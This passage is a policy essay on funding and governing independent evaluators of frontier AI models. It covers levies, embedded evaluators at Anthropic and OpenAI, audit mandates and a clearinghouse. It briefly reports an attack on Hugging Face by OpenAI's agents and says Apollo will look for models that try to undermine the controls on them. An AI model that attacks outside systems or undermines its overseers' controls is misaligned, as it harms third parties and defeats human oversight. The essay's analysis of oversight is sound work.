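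If an evaluation body relies on free computing from developers, any of them could force it to cut its testing by ending the offer. Free computing would help with the budget, because running tests can cost more than the staff. In the invented example, a body with $10 million could employ 33 testers instead of 13 if developers supplied the computing for free.

Companies already give money and credits to British public research. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. With support from Microsoft and others, that brought the fund to more than £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's share is about 8% of AISI's yearly budget. The money supports research projects, not model tests, so OpenAI could not stop a test by withdrawing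 it. It would still be better if AISI had no such tie to a company whose models it tests.

The government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will depend much more on companies. The government is providing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the two companies less than that, since customers pay more for a model than it costs to run. An evaluation body with the same arrangement could lose most of its computing if its relationship with two developers broke down.

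Companies should still give government evaluators free access to their models. A developer that charged the government for every test of its model could make thorough testing unaffordable. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give external evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). A statute could require the same for government tests and have the evaluator buy its other computing on the open market. It would then be illegal for a developer to withhold free access, which is voluntary today.

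### How a levy differs from a fee

If the developers covered by a law earned $100 billion a year in total, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year, the sum Obernolte wants for CAISI. A developer with $40 billion in revenue would pay $40 million, and one with $5 billion would pay $5 million. The $100 billion total is an assumption, but a plausible one, since Anthropic's annualised revenue alone was more than $47 billion in May 2026.

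Now suppose the evaluator raises the same $100 million by charging $5 million for each of 20 tests. A developer that submits eight models pays $40 million, just as it would under the levy. But after a harsh report, it could take its next eight models to a more lenient evaluator, and the first evaluator would lose 40% of its income. Under the levy, the developer owes $40 million regardless of the report's findings and cannot choose who receives the money.

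The levy limits companies' influence over evaluators because the law makes it compulsory and the money goes into a common pool. If each company instead paid a compulsory fee to an evaluator of its choice, the evaluator would depend on its client. If the pool were voluntary, a company could stop contributing, though it could not punish a particular evaluator by doing so.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund under independent management, which would ease the antitrust concerns that can arise when competitors share costs. The fund would pay only assessors with good internal security and a record of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). It would also need an approved list of methods that could change with the technology. The fund could start before a legislature agreed on a levy, if companies chose to contribute.

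A levy has its own problems. If the developers' revenue fell by a third, the 0.1% rate would raise only about $67 million, so the evaluator might hesitate to publish a finding that could hurt sales. The legislature could avoid this by fixing the budget first and then dividing the bill:

developer's payment = evaluator's budget × (developer's revenue ÷ revenue of all covered developers)

With a budget of $100 million, a developer with 40% of the revenue would pay $40 million even if the whole industry shrank.

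Legislators would also have to define revenue. A large technology company may earn money from AI through search, advertising and office software, and it could argue for years about how much of that to count. A developer that gives away a dangerous open-weight model might pay almost nothing, although the model costs as much to test as any other. A minimum payment for each frontier model would help close that gap, but it would be a greater burden on small developers.

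A levy would also leave the budget open to political pressure. Developers could lobby for a lower rate, and if Congress had to approve the spending each year, the evaluator would be as exposed as before. But if the evaluator never needed legislators to approve its budget, it would be harder to hold to account. Congress could instead review the budget every few years, which would give it some control without letting it retaliate quickly.

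A hundred million dollars a year is a small sum for the American or British government, so neither needs a levy on AI companies to fund an evaluator. The better reasons for a levy are that companies would pay for a risk they create and that the funding would be steadier. Britain already gets much of that steadiness by funding AISI from taxes for several years at a time, so the case for a levy is stronger in the United States, where CAISI depends on a new appropriation each year.

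### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. People in the industry call outsiders who work inside a developer "embedded" evaluators.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want to be embedded in AI companies. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. According to Apollo, such tests could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to alarming behaviour, which nobody can learn from the model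 alone. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the point about early development is hard to dispute.

The table gives the terms of three arrangements. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic invites METR | Anthropic | OpenAI agrees to the pilot and approves each person |
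| Who pays | METR takes no payment; Anthropic supplies free model use, equipment and workspace | Anthropic pays Accenture, which also plans to invest its own money | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Planned to be similar to an employee's | An agreed list for six weeks; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions | No settled standards for reporting | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions |

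Six METR employees have access to Anthropic's internal AI tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. METR's first assessment under this system occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is a small team for a company whose research changes every week.

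METR relies on donations, and several developers have given it free access to their models. Because it charges them no fee, it has less to lose by displeasing a company than an ordinary contractor does, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to carry out another evaluation there.

Accenture has the more obvious conflict of interest, because Anthropic is its client. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and look for misalignment. Accenture also earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when customers trust the models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the problem with paying its own evaluator and said pooled or government funding would be better.

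OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the deal.

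Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can read models' raw chains of thought, transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and some of OpenAI's private tests. They may ask for more, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions. Transluce can appeal disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report.

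Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those models could be the most useful source of early warning, because outsiders have no other way to examine them. The committee will see the findings, but governments and the public will not. OpenAI has good reasons to screen people who enter its offices, but it could also use that power to keep out a demanding investigator.

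Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything, but agreed that the pilot falls short of the pledge. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

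Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and points to its disclosure that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An auditor would generally have to step aside after living with or dating the people under audit.

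METR has behaved better than this criticism would suggest, since it told readers that Anthropic had removed most of its most informative evidence. But Gyges is right that METR has little authority. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after an unfavorable report, METR could do little except complain publicly.

### The Illinois audit requirement

A law can stop a developer from ending outside checks altogether. Illinois will be the first American state to do this when it starts requiring yearly audits in 2028.

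A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models. Anthropic launched Fable 5, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 between June and September 2026, so an annual auditor would have examined most of them well after release. The auditor could still check whether the company had followed its safety framework for each release, and whether staff had dealt with the problems their own tests found.

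How much the Illinois audits reveal will depend heavily on who selects the auditors, who pays them and who can redact their reports. If developers hire their own auditors, a company could replace one that wrote a harsh report, as it could under the Great American AI Act. A developer would also have an incentive to claim as much of the report as possible as a trade secret, unless someone else ruled on its claims.

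### A clearinghouse for auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal body stand between developers and auditors. The system would have four parts:

1. The clearinghouse oversees the audit firms directly, on the government's behalf.
2. It accredits only firms that meet minimum standards.
3. Developers that join pay a fee, which helps finance the accredited firms and lets new ones enter the market.
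4. The clearinghouse assigns an auditor to each audit, so the developer cannot choose a lenient one.

The fourth part closely resembles the system that made pollution auditors more honest in Gujarat. The third part compares less well, because plants in Gujarat had to submit to audits, whereas developers could choose whether to join the clearinghouse. The companies with the most to hide would have the most reason to stay out. Those that joined could threaten to leave, and the clearinghouse might soften its rules to keep them. If Congress made the fee compulsory, it would become a levy, and developers could no longer threaten to leave.

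The federation has a legal reason for preferring private auditors to government testers. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The federation expects that decision and the June 2026 ruling on dismissals to weaken the government's own neutral technical oversight, so it wants Congress to give agencies a role in supervising private evaluators instead.

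The argument has some force, since a president can replace the head of an agency much more easily than the staff of several private firms. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and a president who controlled it could withdraw a firm's accreditation or assign a friendly auditor to a favoured company. Congress could make this harder by requiring the clearinghouse to assign auditors at random and publish its reasons for every accreditation decision.

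Random assignment also requires several qualified auditors without conflicts of interest. If only three firms could assess a frontier model properly and one of them advised the developer, the clearinghouse would have two to choose from. The clearinghouse could increase the number of qualified auditors by paying for training and by letting new firms work beside experienced ones.

### Private auditors under public supervision

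Private auditors can pay more than government agencies and hire faster. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that favours private verification, argues that government cannot keep up with the technology and that companies cannot grade their own work. Fathom therefore proposes combining private expertise with public accountability. It also points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are converging on independent verification, but a company may support private audits because it expects to choose the auditor.

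Several auditors may also find more problems than a single government team would. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise and methods, but warns that tests often fail to measure what their designers intend.

An audit of AI safety is hard to define. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with established rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not yet make standard safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. An auditor's verdict would therefore rest largely on personal judgement, which outsiders could not check without seeing the evidence. Cotra thinks talk of "auditing" is premature. If so, a legislature should care more about getting the evidence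 published than about collecting audit certificates.

Security is a reason for government to do the most dangerous work, such as tests that need classified knowledge of weapons. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Governments suffer breaches too, but each new firm that holds a developer's secrets gives attackers another target.

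The supervising agency also needs its own technical staff, because an agency that cannot test a frontier model will struggle to tell a good auditor from a bad one. Private auditing would therefore save less public money than it seems to. With $10 million a year, CAISI would be poorly equipped to run a licensing system as well as its own tests.

Another option is a research centre that the government funds but an outside organisation runs. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department. It could offer competitive salaries while remaining independent of commercial interests, since developers would not be its customers. But the government could still cut the centre's budget, and one of its proposed duties, keeping American companies competitive, creates a conflict of interest.

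Customers and insurers could eventually pay for some audits. The Decoder reported that AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits, raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Even without a legal mandate, business customers and insurers could refuse to deal with a developer that had no audit. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has reason to want an honest report. But insurers usually limit the losses they cover, so they would have little reason to pay for tests for catastrophic risks whose losses would exceed those limits.

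It would be sensible for a public body to test the most dangerous capabilities and for private auditors to check whether companies follow their own procedures. The public body could repeat a random share of the auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If there were 20 audits a year and repeating one cost $1 million, repeating a fifth of them would cost $4 million. A body with $100 million a year could easily afford that, but it would take 40% of what CAISI received in 2026.
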